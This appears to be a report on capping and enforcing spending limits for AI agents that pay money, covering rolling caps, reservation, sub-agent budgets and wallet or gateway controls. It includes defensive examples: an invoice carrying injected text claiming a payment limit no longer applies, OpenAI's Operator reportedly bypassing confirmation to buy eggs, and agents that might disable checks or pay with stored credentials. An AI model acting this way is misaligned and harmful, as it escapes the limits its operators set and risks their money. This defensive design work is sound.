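The program described earlier makes ten payment errors a month. If a confidence trigger catches 95 percent of them, one still gets through every two months, and only a ceiling limits how much that error can cost. The trigger is also needed, because a ceiling alone would let a fraudster collect one $200 refund after another.

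### Nagaraj and Lee's theorem

Nagaraj and Lee argue mathematically that detecting and reversing errors cannot be enough to protect against some losses. Their August 2026 paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They chose its numbers to show how the model behaves and did not estimate them from real systems.

The formula introduced earlier defines expected harm as probability times severity times blast radius. The probability depends on how many steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step has a probability *h* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. In the paper's simulation, an agent takes 12 steps per session. At the ordinary rate of 0.4 percent per step, the chance of a harmful financial action in a session is 4.7 percent. During an attack, the rate rises to 18 percent per step, and the chance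 rises to 91 percent.

Detection and reversal enter the formula through severity:

*severity = size of the harm × (1 − recoverability)*

*recoverability = chance of detecting the harm in time × chance of repairing it once detected*

If a firm detects 90 percent of its errors in time and can repair 80 percent of those, recoverability is 72 percent, and a $10,000 error costs $2,800 on average. If nobody can reverse a payment, recoverability is zero, no matter how good the detection is.

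Recoverability may also fall when a firm needs it most. An attacker who causes harmful actions may also hide the evidence and try to move the money before anyone can recover it. In the simulation, an attack cuts recoverability from 85 percent to 25 percent. The expected loss is 2.1 times what the firm would calculate by multiplying the averages, largely because such changes happen together.

The theorem itself, Theorem 1.6 in the paper, concerns the worst sessions rather than the average one. The firm sets a tolerance for its *expected shortfall*, which here means the average loss in the worst 1 percent of sessions. It has three kinds of control. It can review actions, improve its ability to reverse them and contain their effects, or prevent a class of irreversible actions by making them impossible. Let θ be the least that one of these irreversible actions costs, and let *p* be the share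 of sessions that contain one under the worst attack the firm considers. Without prevention,

*expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p / 0.01)*

no matter how much the firm spends on review and reversal. If the right-hand side exceeds the firm's tolerance, the firm needs prevention.

In the paper's example, θ is $50,000, *p* is about 0.59 percent, and the tolerance is $2,500. Out of 10,000 sessions, the worst 1 percent is 100, and about 59 contain an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. The average loss across the worst 100 is therefore at least $29,500, about twelve times the tolerance. The paper's figure, calculated from an unrounded *p*, is $29,708. The simulated average was much higher, about $148,000, because most of the irreversible losses were well above $50,000. The cheapest acceptable design in the example made about 99 percent of these actions impossible.

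### How much the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that neither review nor reversal can reduce the irreversible loss. This is true of reversal by definition, and it is also true of an alarm that goes off after the money has gone. But it is often false of review before a payment, because the reviewer can reject the transfer.

Much of the conclusion is therefore already in the assumption, since no amount of review will reduce a loss that review cannot affect. The theorem adds a way to calculate when such losses are large and frequent enough to exceed a firm's tolerance. If the irreversible actions in the example cost $50 each instead of $50,000 or more, they would add only about $30 to the average loss in the worst sessions, which the firm could tolerate.

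Nagaraj and Lee concede that review weakens their result. If reviewers block an irreversible action with probability *q*, the lower bound shrinks to (1 − *q*) times its original value. Blocking 90 percent of such actions would reduce the bound in the example to about $2,970, still above the $2,500 tolerance. Blocking about 92 percent would bring it below the tolerance. The theorem would then no longer rule out relying on review, although it would not show that review was enough. Nagaraj and Lee accept that their conclusion depends on how each system is built and that a firm must justify the assumption case by case.

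A separate simulation in the paper does let reviewers stop irreversible actions. They block 90 percent of the harmful actions they examine, but more actions can need review at once than they can handle. Even with heavy review, an irreversible loss occurs in about 0.066 percent of sessions, or about 660 times a year for a firm that runs a million sessions annually. The average loss in the worst sessions also stays above the tolerance. This supports prevention at high volume, but the result depends on the numbers chosen for the simulation. A firm that makes only 100 large transfers a year can have two people check each one.

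The paper also groups limits on blast radius with reversal, and its theorem assumes that nothing in this group affects irreversible losses. But a hard cap of $500 on every outgoing transfer makes a single $50,000 transfer impossible, so it belongs with prevention. So does a rule that a person must approve every large transfer, provided the agent cannot bypass it. The theorem is a good argument against relying on alarms, refunds or spot checks for large irreversible payments, but not against caps or compulsory approval.

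### When reversal works

Reversal works best while the error is still an entry in one firm's ledger. The firm can correct the entry without asking anyone, as long as it knows what the right balance was and nobody has acted on the wrong one. Suppose the refund program stuck in a loop issues store credit instead of bank transfers. After an hour it has created $720,000 of credit, but the store can delete whatever customers have not spent.

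Once money has left the firm, getting it back depends on whoever received it. A completed trade is also hard to undo, because the firm has to make the opposite trade at whatever price the market now offers. *The Law of Stop* describes this process as slow, costly and incomplete.

The law sometimes lets customers correct a payment, but the process is slow. Aldridge and Krawciw describe Regulation E, a US rule that requires financial institutions to investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorized or mistaken electronic transfer. An institution typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary decision and 45 days to reach a final one. The process begins with a consumer's complaint, so it is little help to a firm whose own agent has paid out too much.

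A firm has to detect a ledger error before anyone can withdraw, spend or trade the money. An exchange that lets customers use new credits immediately may have only seconds to find a mistake. Holding unusually large credits for a day would give it a day to check them. Bithumb had no such hold, so recipients could sell coins before it suspended trading.

### Paying for the loss

Compensation leaves the error in place and changes who bears the cost. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compensation system for AI agents, the Agentic Risk Standard. It sets rules for holding fees, releasing a customer's money to an agent, and paying claims when a job goes wrong. Lead author Wenyue Hua explains the motive in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026): safety research makes failure less likely, but "probability is not a guarantee."

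The paper works through an example in which a customer asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The customer and the company providing the agent sign an agreement that fixes the task, the amount and a $2 fee. A third party holds the fee in *escrow* until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job. An *underwriter*, in effect an insurer, charges the customer a 20-cent premium and requires the provider to put up $1 as collateral. The agent receives the $10 only after these steps. If the job fails, the customer gets the fee back. If the policy covers the failure, the underwriter also pays the customer's loss up to an agreed limit, and the provider may forfeit its collateral.

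Most of this allocates a loss instead of preventing one. Hua and colleagues themselves say that escrow, collateral and insurance do not eliminate failures. But some parts of the standard do act in advance:

- **The release check.** The payment software releases the customer's money only if it has the required approvals and the amount and destination match the signed agreement. This is a structural limit outside the agent. An agreement for a $300 gift would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's transfer of 52 million tokens. The check cannot stop the agent from making a bad trade with money it has properly received.
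- **Fee escrow.** The customer does not pay for work that the agent fails to deliver. This protects the fee, not the money that the agent trades or transfers.
- **Collateral.** A provider that must risk its own money may turn down a job that is likely to fail.

In a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent, insurance and collateral cut customers' losses by 24 to 61 percent compared with a market without insurance, depending on the underwriter's markup on premiums. Failures fell by 12 to 23 percent because collateral requirements led to the cancellation of some risky jobs. The simulation was not calibrated to real failure rates. The 61 percent figure is too optimistic, since it comes from a run with no markup, in which the underwriter became insolvent. The measure of loss also leaves out the premiums customers paid.

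A customer who declines the premium, or whose provider refuses to post collateral, can also sign an override and go ahead uninsured, accepting the whole risk. This may happen most often with the riskiest jobs, for which the underwriter demands the most collateral. The simulation assumes that only 10 percent of providers will post collateral equal to the full amount at stake, and that half of the customers whose providers refuse will go ahead anyway. On those assumptions, 45 percent of such jobs run without insurance and another 45 percent do not run at all.

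Even when insurance pays out in full, somebody still bears the loss. A hard limit can help the underwriter, because a policy is easier to price when the agent cannot lose more than a known amount.

### Which errors can wait for detection

Detection may be enough if a firm can bear the unrecoverable losses it could suffer before a stop takes effect. Otherwise, it needs a limit that acts before the money moves. Insurance can raise the amount the firm can bear, but only up to the policy's maximum payout and only for the failures it covers.

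| Error | Loss before a stop | Can the firm undo it? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading program slowly changes its behavior within its limits | Usually builds up over many trades | Only by trading again at the current price | Detection |
| A program issues too much store credit | Whatever customers spend before the correction | Yes, for unspent credit | Detection and reversal |
| An exchange credits customers with coins it does not hold | Potentially all of its real coins | Only until customers trade or withdraw them | Preventive check against holdings, with a hold on large credits |
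| A refund program sends repeated bank transfers | Rate multiplied by delay | Only with help from others | Rolling cap, then detection |
| An agent sends one oversized payment to an outside account | The full payment | Only with help from others | Per-action cap or compulsory approval |

Some harmful errors do not break any rule that a firm could write in advance. For example, a fraud model may begin to reject honest customers from one neighborhood, although each rejection looks reasonable by itself. A cap on payments would not prevent this, and a person reviewing one case at a time might not see the pattern. The firm has to look for it across many decisions, then correct the model and compensate the rejected customers.

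## How does a cap bound a loss, and how high should it be?

A cap acts before the money moves, so a firm can calculate in advance the most that a fault could cost. The calculation is short, but it is only as accurate as the system's count of what the agent has spent.

### From two caps to a maximum loss

Aldridge and Krawciw give each agent a per-action cap and a rolling cap. Let *v* be the value of an action, such as the amount of a refund or the increase in a credit limit. The agent may act without approval only if

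*v ≤ κ*

where κ (kappa) is the per-action cap. The rolling cap, *K*, applies to periods of length Δ (delta):

*total of v within any period of length Δ ≤ K*

A breach of K halts all of the agent's unapproved actions until someone has reviewed them. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that the institution score actions that have no price, such as suspending a customer's account, on a severity scale so that the same caps cover them.

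Suppose an agent pays suppliers from an account that holds $100,000. The per-action cap κ is $5,000, and the cap K on total payments is $25,000 in any 24 hours. A fault then makes the agent pay out $5,000 every two seconds. The per-action cap lets every payment through, because none exceeds $5,000. Without K, the account would be empty after 20 payments, 38 seconds after the first. With K, the payments stop after five.

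If nobody fixes the fault, it can start paying again a day later, when the first five payments drop out of the 24-hour count. To find the most it can take, let *D* be the time the fault lasts and *B* the balance of the account. Divide D into consecutive stretches of length Δ, the last of which may be shorter. There are D/Δ of them, rounded up. Each stretch fits inside one period of length Δ, so the agent can pay out at most K during it. The agent also cannot pay out more than the account holds. Therefore

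*loss ≤ min(B, K × ⌈D/Δ⌉)*

where the half-brackets mean "rounded up." Three unnoticed days cost up to $75,000. A few seconds into the fourth day, the account could be empty. The rolling cap has stretched a 38-second loss over three days, which gives people a realistic chance to step in.

κ does not appear in this formula because a fast, repeating fault reaches K whatever the size of each payment. It matters when there are only a few wrong payments. A single payment with a misplaced decimal point can cost at most $5,000 with κ in place, but $25,000 with K alone.

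The formula gives the worst-case loss. Correct payments use the same allowance, so if the agent had already paid $10,000 that day, the fault could cause a loss of only $15,000. But once faulty payments have used up the allowance, genuine suppliers may have to wait a day for their money.

### Caps that reset at midnight

The bound depends on K applying to any 24 hours rather than to each calendar day. Suppose K is $25,000 per calendar day and the fault begins a few seconds before midnight. The agent pays out $25,000 before the count resets and another $25,000 after, so the account loses $50,000 in 18 seconds. A longer fault can also touch one more calendar day than the formula allows for. A three-day fault that starts just before midnight on Monday runs into Thursday, so the agent gets four daily allowances and can empty the account.

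Both rolling and calendar caps are in use. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* sets a rolling 24-hour limit on what can leave a type of cryptocurrency wallet. For payment cards, Stripe's *spending controls* start each date-based period at midnight UTC, and Wise's *card management* rules reset daily limits at midnight. Qonto, which provides business accounts, switched its card limits from a rolling 30 days to calendar months. A customer with a €1,000 limit who withdrew €400 on 5 January used to regain that €400 of allowance on 5 February, and now regains it on 1 February. Calendar limits are easier to follow, but the same customer can now withdraw €1,000 on the last day of a month and another €1,000 the next day.

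A firm whose provider offers only a midnight reset can set the daily cap at half the amount it is willing to lose in any 24 hours. A 24-hour period spans at most two calendar days, so a daily cap of $12,500 limits the total in that period to $25,000.

### Several agents with separate caps

Ten agents like the one in the example, each with its own account and caps, can lose $250,000 in a day without any exceeding a cap. That requires the same fault to reach all ten, which is plausible if they run on the same model. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore recommend also watching the total across agents that share a model or a payment system.

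A shared cap limits the agents' total loss. Wise, for example, sets one spending limit for all cards created under the same profile. If the ten agents shared a daily cap of $25,000, they could lose at most $25,000 a day between them. But one faulty agent could use up the whole cap in eight seconds, leaving nothing for the other nine. A compromise would be to cap each agent at $25,000 and the group at $60,000, so that one faulty agent would still leave $35,000 for the rest.

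### Requests that arrive together

The formula assumes that the system counts each payment before it allows the next. Many programs instead check the remaining allowance, make the payment, and record it afterwards. Suppose the agent has already paid $20,000 today and sends ten requests for $5,000 at the same moment. If the program checks all ten before recording any of them, each check shows $5,000 remaining, so all ten payments go out and the day's total reaches $70,000.

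Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this error with three AI agents that shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent made one call to a language model, costing 23 units. In all 30 trials where the program checked the budget before the call and recorded the cost afterwards, all three agents passed the check and together spent 69 units. When the program set aside the money before each call, none of 30 trials exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the error works rather than how often it occurs.

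Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of AI agents overrunning their budgets, mostly through charges for using language models. The most expensive came to about $2,150. In a wider set of 110 reports and feature requests, 11 concerned work handed to several agents at once. Khan searched public software forums for failures, so these counts don't measure how common overruns are.

A late count of spending has the same effect as a missing one. Stripe warns that its card totals can lag behind spending by up to 30 seconds. With that delay, the faulty agent in the example would make 19 payments, losing $95,000, before the first five showed up in the total. Stripe also caps each card authorization at $10,000, but that does not help when each payment is within the limit.

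The remedy is to *reserve* the amount before acting. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe a procedure with four steps. They designed it to limit how much text an agent's language models process, but it works equally well for payments:

1. **Reserve.** The system checks the allowance and sets aside the full amount in a single operation that no other request can interrupt.
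2. **Dispatch.** It records that it is about to send the payment, and then sends it.
3. **Settle.** When confirmation arrives, it moves the actual cost from "reserved" to "spent" and returns any excess to the allowance.
4. **Verify and release.** It checks the outcome before it lets the agent see the result and continue.

With ten simultaneous requests and $5,000 remaining, the first request to reserve takes the $5,000 and the other nine fail.

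Reserving money for a supplier payment is easy because the amount is known. If the cost depends on a market price or on how much text a model produces, the system has to reserve a maximum, and a cautious maximum ties up money. In Khan's experiment, each of the three agents had to reserve 31 units for a call that cost 23, so only one could run. Across a larger set of calls, Khan's default estimate reserved about six times the actual cost on average. A more exact method reserved close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

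### Payments with an unknown outcome

Reservation has its own weak point. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget for two payments. The second agent makes its payment. The first reserves its share and sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while the system treats the payment as failed and returns the reserved money to the budget, and the second agent spends it. Then the first agent's payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments from a budget for two.

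Waiting longer does not solve this, because a failed payment still looks exactly like one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the amount reserved until the payment service confirms either that the payment went through or that it did not and never will. If neither confirmation comes, the system writes off the allowance. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, similarly charges the maximum when it cannot establish the actual cost.

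Because of this caution, a lost message can tie up $5,000 of allowance for a long time, even though the money never left the account. Zhu and Wang tested their method by simulating crashes, repeated messages and late payments, and spending stayed within the budget in every case they tried. Their proof assumes that the agent can pay only through the service that checks the reservation.

Many payment systems attach a unique reference to each payment, so that a request sent twice is paid only once. This does not replace reservation, because two payments with different references can still draw on the same $5,000.

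### More money than the account holds

If a bank transfer tops the account up to $100,000 whenever it runs low, B is really the balance of the account the transfers come from. K still holds, which is a good reason not to rely on a balance ceiling alone.

Credit has a similar effect. Stripe's documentation for *post fund with dynamic reserves*, a way for businesses to fund the cards they issue, includes a sample account whose spending limit is 2.4 times its deposit. On those terms, an agent with $100,000 on deposit could spend $240,000.

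A rolling cap can also allow more outflow if the system subtracts incoming money from outgoing money, which is called *netting*. In Cosmos' *setting limits*, a guide for operators of linked blockchains, a cap of 10 lets a token's net outflow reach 10 percent of its supply in each period. Cosmos also resets the count at the end of each period, so it has the midnight problem too.

Wormhole, which moves tokens between blockchains, limits the total value that can leave each blockchain in 24 hours and queues any transfer that would exceed the limit. Several blockchains were often close to their limits, partly because traders were moving the same assets in and out, so other users had to wait. Wormhole developers proposed netting inflows against outflows to free the allowance that these round trips used up. Their code cautiously restricted netting to listed versions of three tokens pegged to the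 dollar.

A cap that subtracts a trading agent's sales from its purchases can miss a loss completely. Suppose a faulty agent buys $5,000 of shares and sells them again every two seconds, losing $25 each time to fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Its net spending stays close to zero, but after a little over two hours it has lost $95,000. A cap on gross value, which counts every purchase and sale in full, would have stopped it after five trades. Aldridge and Krawciw's rolling cap is a gross cap because it adds up the value of every action.

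### Losses larger than the recorded value

The formula also assumes that an action cannot lose more than its recorded value *v*. A wrong unit breaks this assumption, as it did in different ways at Citigroup and Bithumb. A cap that only checks whether a number exceeds 5,000 will allow a payout of 2,000 bitcoin as well as one of 2,000 won. Zhu and Wang propose attaching a unit to every allowance and forbidding conversion between units without separate authorization.

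A cap can also fail if it accepts negative amounts. A payment of −$50,000 is below any cap, and adding it to the day's total creates $50,000 of new allowance. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for AI agents, had a fault of this kind in version 0.0.3, where an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one. Version 0.0.4 fixed this by requiring every amount to be zero or more.

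Some trades can lose more than the amount traded, and for these *v* should be the largest possible loss. For example, if an agent borrows shares, sells them for $5,000, and has to buy them back after the price has tripled, it loses $10,000. The possible loss on such a sale has no maximum, because a share price can rise without limit. The firm therefore has to forbid these sales or require the agent to buy protection, such as an option to buy the shares back at a fixed price.

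In other cases, nobody knows the cost until the action is over. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what AI agents consume, checks usage between actions and cannot interrupt one that is under way. In one of its trials, an agent had a budget of 40,000 *tokens*, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure and bill model use. It had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Khan tested five common ways of limiting agents on a task that kept failing and retrying, and all five let the agent exceed its budget in every trial. Three of them limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and the other two counted the cost only after the agent had incurred it. Zhu and Wang conclude that there is no firm bound on the loss if nothing can enforce a maximum charge on an action.

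### Consistency constraints

A consistency constraint, such as the rule that a refund may not exceed the original charge, has to cover totals. If the rule compares each refund separately with a $200 charge, every payment in the $200 refund loop passes. The rule that works is

*earlier refunds on the charge + this refund ≤ the charge*

This stops the program after one refund, provided the figure for earlier refunds comes from a separate source, such as the payment provider's list of completed transfers. The program's own record would omit the first refund, because the program got stuck by failing to record it. If both sides of a constraint depend on the same faulty record, they will agree even when both are wrong.

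A constraint can also protect the allowance itself. At any moment, each dollar of the agent's $25,000 should be in exactly one place:

*allowance = spent + reserved + available*

If the agent has spent $15,000 in the past 24 hours and reserved $5,000, then $5,000 should be available. If a software error raises the available amount to $10,000, the parts add up to $30,000 instead of $25,000, and the system can stop before the agent spends the extra money. Chen and colleagues use a similar equation that also separates money held for individual tasks from money held for recovery after a failure. Zhu and Wang add categories for money in transit between agents, payments with an unknown outcome, and allowance that the system has written off.

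Books that balance can still be wrong. When a system treats a late payment as failed and returns the $5,000 to the allowance, "reserved" falls by $5,000 and "available" rises by $5,000. The total is still $25,000, although the supplier may already have the money. Zhu and Wang therefore also require every outgoing payment to match exactly one reservation and not exceed it. The payment service checks this before it accepts a request, so a payment without a valid reservation never goes out. If a cost still turns out to be higher than the amount reserved, Chen and colleagues specify that the system should treat this as a fault in its own controls and end the run.

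Requiring records to match exactly is not always practical, because fees, exchange rates and rounding produce small differences between correct records. A system that halts over a missing cent will halt often. Tolerating small differences solves this, but their total also needs a cap, because an error of one cent in each of a million payments adds up to $10,000.

A consistency constraint also cannot catch an error that leaves the records in agreement. If the agent pays a genuine invoice in full but sends the money to the wrong supplier, the amounts match, so catching the error requires a constraint on the recipient as well.

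### Passing an allowance to sub-agents

An AI agent can hand part of its work to other agents, called *sub-agents*, which may also need to spend money. Suppose the agent with the $25,000 rolling cap starts three sub-agents and gives each a copy of its limit. If each limit is checked separately, the four agents can pay out $100,000 in a day.

Treating money like a permission is a mistake because two sub-agents cannot both spend the same dollar. By contrast, an agent can safely copy a permission, as Zhu and Wang point out. If it may pay approved suppliers, it can give two sub-agents the same permission, and neither can do anything the original agent could not.

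An allowance therefore has to be divided:

*the agent's own spending + the allowances it gives to sub-agents ≤ its own allowance*

The agent might give $10,000 to sub-agent A and $5,000 to sub-agent B, and keep $10,000. A might then pass $6,000 to a helper and keep $4,000. The four agents then hold $25,000 in total. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the total can never exceed the first agent's allowance if every agent follows this rule. The proof starts with the agents that have no sub-agents. Each spends no more than its allowance, so the agent above it and everything below that agent together stay within that agent's allowance. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the first agent. The software can check the whole plan before any agent starts work.

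Software can enforce the rule by splitting the allowance or by sharing it. *Concordat* splits it, subtracting the sub-agent's share from the allowance of the agent that hands over the work. *Agent libOS* shares it, charging each expense to the agent that incurs it and to every agent above it. If A's helper spends $1,000, the remaining allowances of the helper, A and the original agent each fall by $1,000.

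Splitting a cap among sub-agents can leave money idle with one while another runs short. Sharing the cap avoids this, but every payment must be checked against the same total. If the connection between two computers fails, both may still show the last $5,000 as available. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can keep shared money safely spendable on both sides of a broken connection, so each side can safely spend only what it received before the break.

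*Agent Contracts* reduces the drawback of splitting a budget. It typically holds back 10 to 15 percent of the budget at the start, and agents return what they have not used to a common pool when they finish. In a test with 50 research tasks, each shared among three agents, the allocations never exceeded the total.

Returning money creates a way for an allowance to grow. If A has spent $7,000 of its $10,000, it should return $3,000, and only after its last payments have settled. If the original agent could instead shut A down and start a replacement with a fresh $10,000, it could do this repeatedly. A program that restarts after every failure would do the same, even if nobody meant to evade the cap. Chen and colleagues block this by giving each part of a task its normal allowance only once. Restarting or renaming an agent does not provide another, and all recovery attempts draw on one fixed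 pool that cannot be refilled.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds that limits may only fall with each handover and that a sub-agent inherits the count of what the agent above it has already used. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can never reach more than the agent above it could. The proof covers only a single chain of agents, so two sub-agents working in parallel still need separate shares of the limit or a common count that handles one request at a time.

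Sub-agents A and B may also both pass work to a third agent, such as a reviewer. Zhu and Wang let the reviewer combine the two allowances, for a total of $15,000, only if the allowances come from separate funds and A and B give them up.

### Choosing the per-action cap

A low κ sends many correct payments to a person, and a high κ lets larger errors through. To compare caps, a firm can estimate the daily cost of each:

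*daily cost = N × (c × share of actions above κ + q × κ)*

*N* is the number of actions a day, *c* is the cost of one review, and *q* is the probability that an action is wrong. This example uses a larger firm than the first example. Its agents make 1,000 payments a day, a review costs $10, and one payment in 10,000 is wrong.

| Cap (κ) | Payments above the cap | Reviews a day | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total per day |
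|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10% | 100 | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| $5,000 | 1% | 10 | $100 | $500 | $600 |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $10 | $5,000 | $5,010 |

The $5,000 cap costs the least of these three. Raising the cap from $500 to $5,000 saves $900 in reviews and adds $450 in errors. Raising it to $50,000 saves only another $90 in reviews and adds $4,500 in errors.

The best cap may lie between the values in the table. In this example, the share of payments above the cap is always $50 divided by κ. If that pattern also holds in between, the total is lowest where reviews and errors cost the same, at

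*κ = √($50 × c / q)*

This gives a cap of about $2,240 and a daily cost of about $450. The best cap does not depend on the number of payments, so a firm with ten times the volume would choose the same one, provided its payments had the same mix of sizes. The firm probably does not know its error rate exactly, but the square root makes the cap less sensitive to that rate. If the true rate were four times as high, the best cap would fall only by half.

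The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error above the cap and that every other error costs the full amount of the cap. Both assumptions make low caps look better than they are. Tired reviewers miss errors, especially when they see 100 payments a day and almost all are correct. And most errors under a $50,000 cap would involve ordinary payments worth far less than that. The cost of a review should also include the cost of making a supplier or customer wait, which would raise the best cap.

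The firm can adjust the formula if it expects to recover some of the money. In the previous section's example, detection and repair recovered 72 percent of an error on average. That leaves 28 percent as a loss, which raises the best cap to about $4,230. Aldridge and Krawciw also set a much lower cap for an agent that carries out actions itself than for one that drafts them for a person to confirm.

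A firm may still choose a lower cap than the formula suggests if it couldn't survive a loss as large as the suggested cap, because the formula considers only averages. Suppose only one payment in a million is wrong. The $50,000 cap now costs $60 a day and the $5,000 cap costs $105. But at 1,000 payments a day, the firm can expect an error about once every 1,000 days, or about a 31 percent chance of at least one in any year. If a $50,000 loss would bankrupt the firm, the lower cap is worth the extra $45 a day.

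### Choosing the rolling cap

The most a firm can afford to lose sets an upper limit on K. If that amount is *L*, the earlier formula gives

*K ≤ L / ⌈D/Δ⌉*

where D is now the longest time that a fault could go unnoticed. Suppose the firm in the first example can afford to lose $50,000 and nobody looks at the account over a three-day weekend. K should then be no higher than about $16,700 in any 24 hours.

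A cap must be high enough for ordinary business. When normal use comes close to the cap, transfers can end up waiting, as they do in Wormhole's queues. Chen and colleagues estimate what normal use requires by measuring consumption on tasks that ran correctly, taking a value near the top of the range, and testing it on tasks they had set aside. A firm could do the same with its daily payment totals, leaving out any days on which it knows something went wrong. An unusually busy day can still exceed all past totals.

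The two limits may conflict. If suppliers need $22,000 on a busy day, a cap of $16,700 will hold up genuine payments. The firm could let a person approve the excess, as MetaMask does by asking for a second form of authentication. It could also queue the excess until earlier payments drop out of the count, as Wormhole does. Or it could have someone check the account during the weekend, so that no fault goes unnoticed for more than two days. K could then be $25,000.

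Adding a second cap over a shorter period can reduce the loss further. If the firm adds a cap of $10,000 in any hour to its cap of $25,000 in any 24 hours, the faulty agent is stopped after two payments instead of five. If an alarm then brings someone to the account within the hour, the loss stays at $10,000. But the firm can no longer pay three genuine $5,000 invoices in the same hour without approval.

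## Where must a limit be enforced?

A cap works only if every payment must pass through the software that checks it. That software can run inside the agent, at the payment network, or somewhere in between. Its location determines which errors it can catch and who can switch it off.

Take one order and one payment. The order starts with a fund manager who tells a trading program to buy 20,000 shares at about $50 each, for a total of $1 million. The program splits the purchase into 100 orders of 200 shares and sends them through a broker to an exchange. The payment starts with an AI agent that reads a supplier's invoice for $4,000 and pays it from an account holding $100,000. On the way out, each can meet a limit at five points:

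| Enforcement point | What it can check | Who can change the limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the software | The purpose of the action, as the software understands it | Anyone who can write the text or settings that the software reads | Whatever the software misunderstands |
| The software's own code | Each action against a fixed number, and small orders against the whole purchase | Developers, and anyone who takes over the computer | Other programs' actions, and faults that also affect the check |
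| Account or wallet | Amount, asset, recipient and available money | The account's administrators, and whoever adds money | The reason for the payment |
| Gateway of the firm or its broker | Totals across many programs, and the firm's own records | Risk staff, if the firm has kept this power from traders and developers | Anything that leaves by another route |
| Exchange or payment network | Each order or payment as it arrives | The exchange or network | The original plan, and the firm's activity elsewhere |

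A faulty agent is less able to tamper with the outer enforcement points, but those points have less information about what an action is for. Most firms therefore need limits at more than one point.

### Inside the software

If the fund manager types 200,000 shares instead of 20,000, a conventional trading program takes the number as its goal and has nothing to compare it with. An AI agent may catch this kind of error by reading earlier invoices and noticing, for example, that a supplier who normally charges $400 is now charging $4,000. But anyone who can put text in front of the agent can mislead it, such as by writing on an invoice that the payment limit no longer applies.

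An agent can also ignore its instructions without an attacker's help. When a Washington Post journalist was using OpenAI's Operator agent, it bypassed its safeguards and spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm the purchase. Denton gives this example in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog.

A limit in the program's code does not depend on the agent's judgment. In its February 2026 guidance, ESMA recommends writing hard limits into the trading algorithm itself where possible, so that no order above them can get through.

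The code is also a good place to catch a loop, because the program has the size of the whole purchase. Suppose it fails to record its completed orders and keeps buying 200 shares at a time. Each order is worth $10,000, so a $50,000 cap on single orders would never stop it. A limit on the running total would stop it after 100 orders, when it had bought all 20,000 shares. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well as the small ones, and to check that the small orders do not add up to more than the original.

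Knight's router had a counter of this kind until a change to the router's code disabled it. An AI agent that can edit files or run commands might itself disable a check, or use a stored password to pay without going through it. At least one hard limit therefore has to be enforced where the software cannot change it.

### A wallet that controls the key

Fireblocks, which provides cryptocurrency wallets to businesses, documents a payment agent that has no spending cap of its own. The agent pays for online services through x402, a system that lets software buy access to a web page or data feed at the moment of requesting it. A payment has four steps:

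1. The agent requests the service and the merchant quotes a price.
2. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign a payment authorization. It cannot sign one alone, because it never holds the *private key*, the secret code needed to spend from the wallet.
3. Fireblocks compares the request with the customer's policy rules. It then signs, refuses, or asks a person to approve the payment in a phone app.
4. If Fireblocks signs, the merchant's payment processor completes the transfer on the blockchain.

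The policy rules can cap each action and the hourly or daily total, and can list the permitted assets and recipients. Fireblocks suggests matching the per-action cap to the price of a single purchase, such as one dollar or less. The rules run on Fireblocks' side, so they are supposed to hold even if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent.

The money in the wallet is a second limit. Fireblocks advises customers to give each agent a small working budget and top it up on a schedule. Suppose a firm tops up a wallet to $200 every Monday and caps spending at $50 a day. An attacker who controls the agent can take $50 a day and empty the wallet by Thursday. Each limit protects the firm if the other is set wrong, but not if both are. If someone mistypes the daily cap as $5,000, the attacker can still take only $200 before the next top-up. If someone puts $20,000 in the wallet by mistake,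 the attacker can still take only $50 a day.

The agent can also check the balance before it pays, but this only avoids requests that the wallet cannot cover. Without a per-action cap, a merchant who raised a price from $1 to $40 could receive the full $40, because that is within the $50 daily cap.

Fireblocks recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the policy rules, so that no single person can raise an agent's limits. The same reasoning applies to top-ups, since adding money raises the balance ceiling. Fireblocks also recommends giving each agent its own wallet and credentials, so that a compromised agent cannot spend another agent's money and the firm can cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

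The wallet has no information about the purchase, so if an approved merchant sells the agent the same useless file 50 times at $1 each, every payment satisfies the rules. Fireblocks also offers checks inside the agent, including a list of permitted merchant websites and a confirmation step, but treats them as a supplement to the policy rules.

This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it explains the design without showing how well it works. Fireblocks warns that a badly written rule, too much money in the wallet, or too broad a list of recipients can cause a permanent loss, because nobody can reverse the transfers.

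### A gateway for all of a firm's software

A gateway is a program through which a firm's other programs must send their requests. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends using one to enforce agents' budgets. These budgets cover running costs, such as model usage and calls to outside tools, but the same structure would also suit limits on payments to suppliers.

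AWS places the rules at a gateway outside the agent's *control loop*, the cycle in which the agent reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. The gateway checks each request before passing it on. An attacker who manipulates the agent with a cleverly worded document can change its requests but not the gateway's rules.

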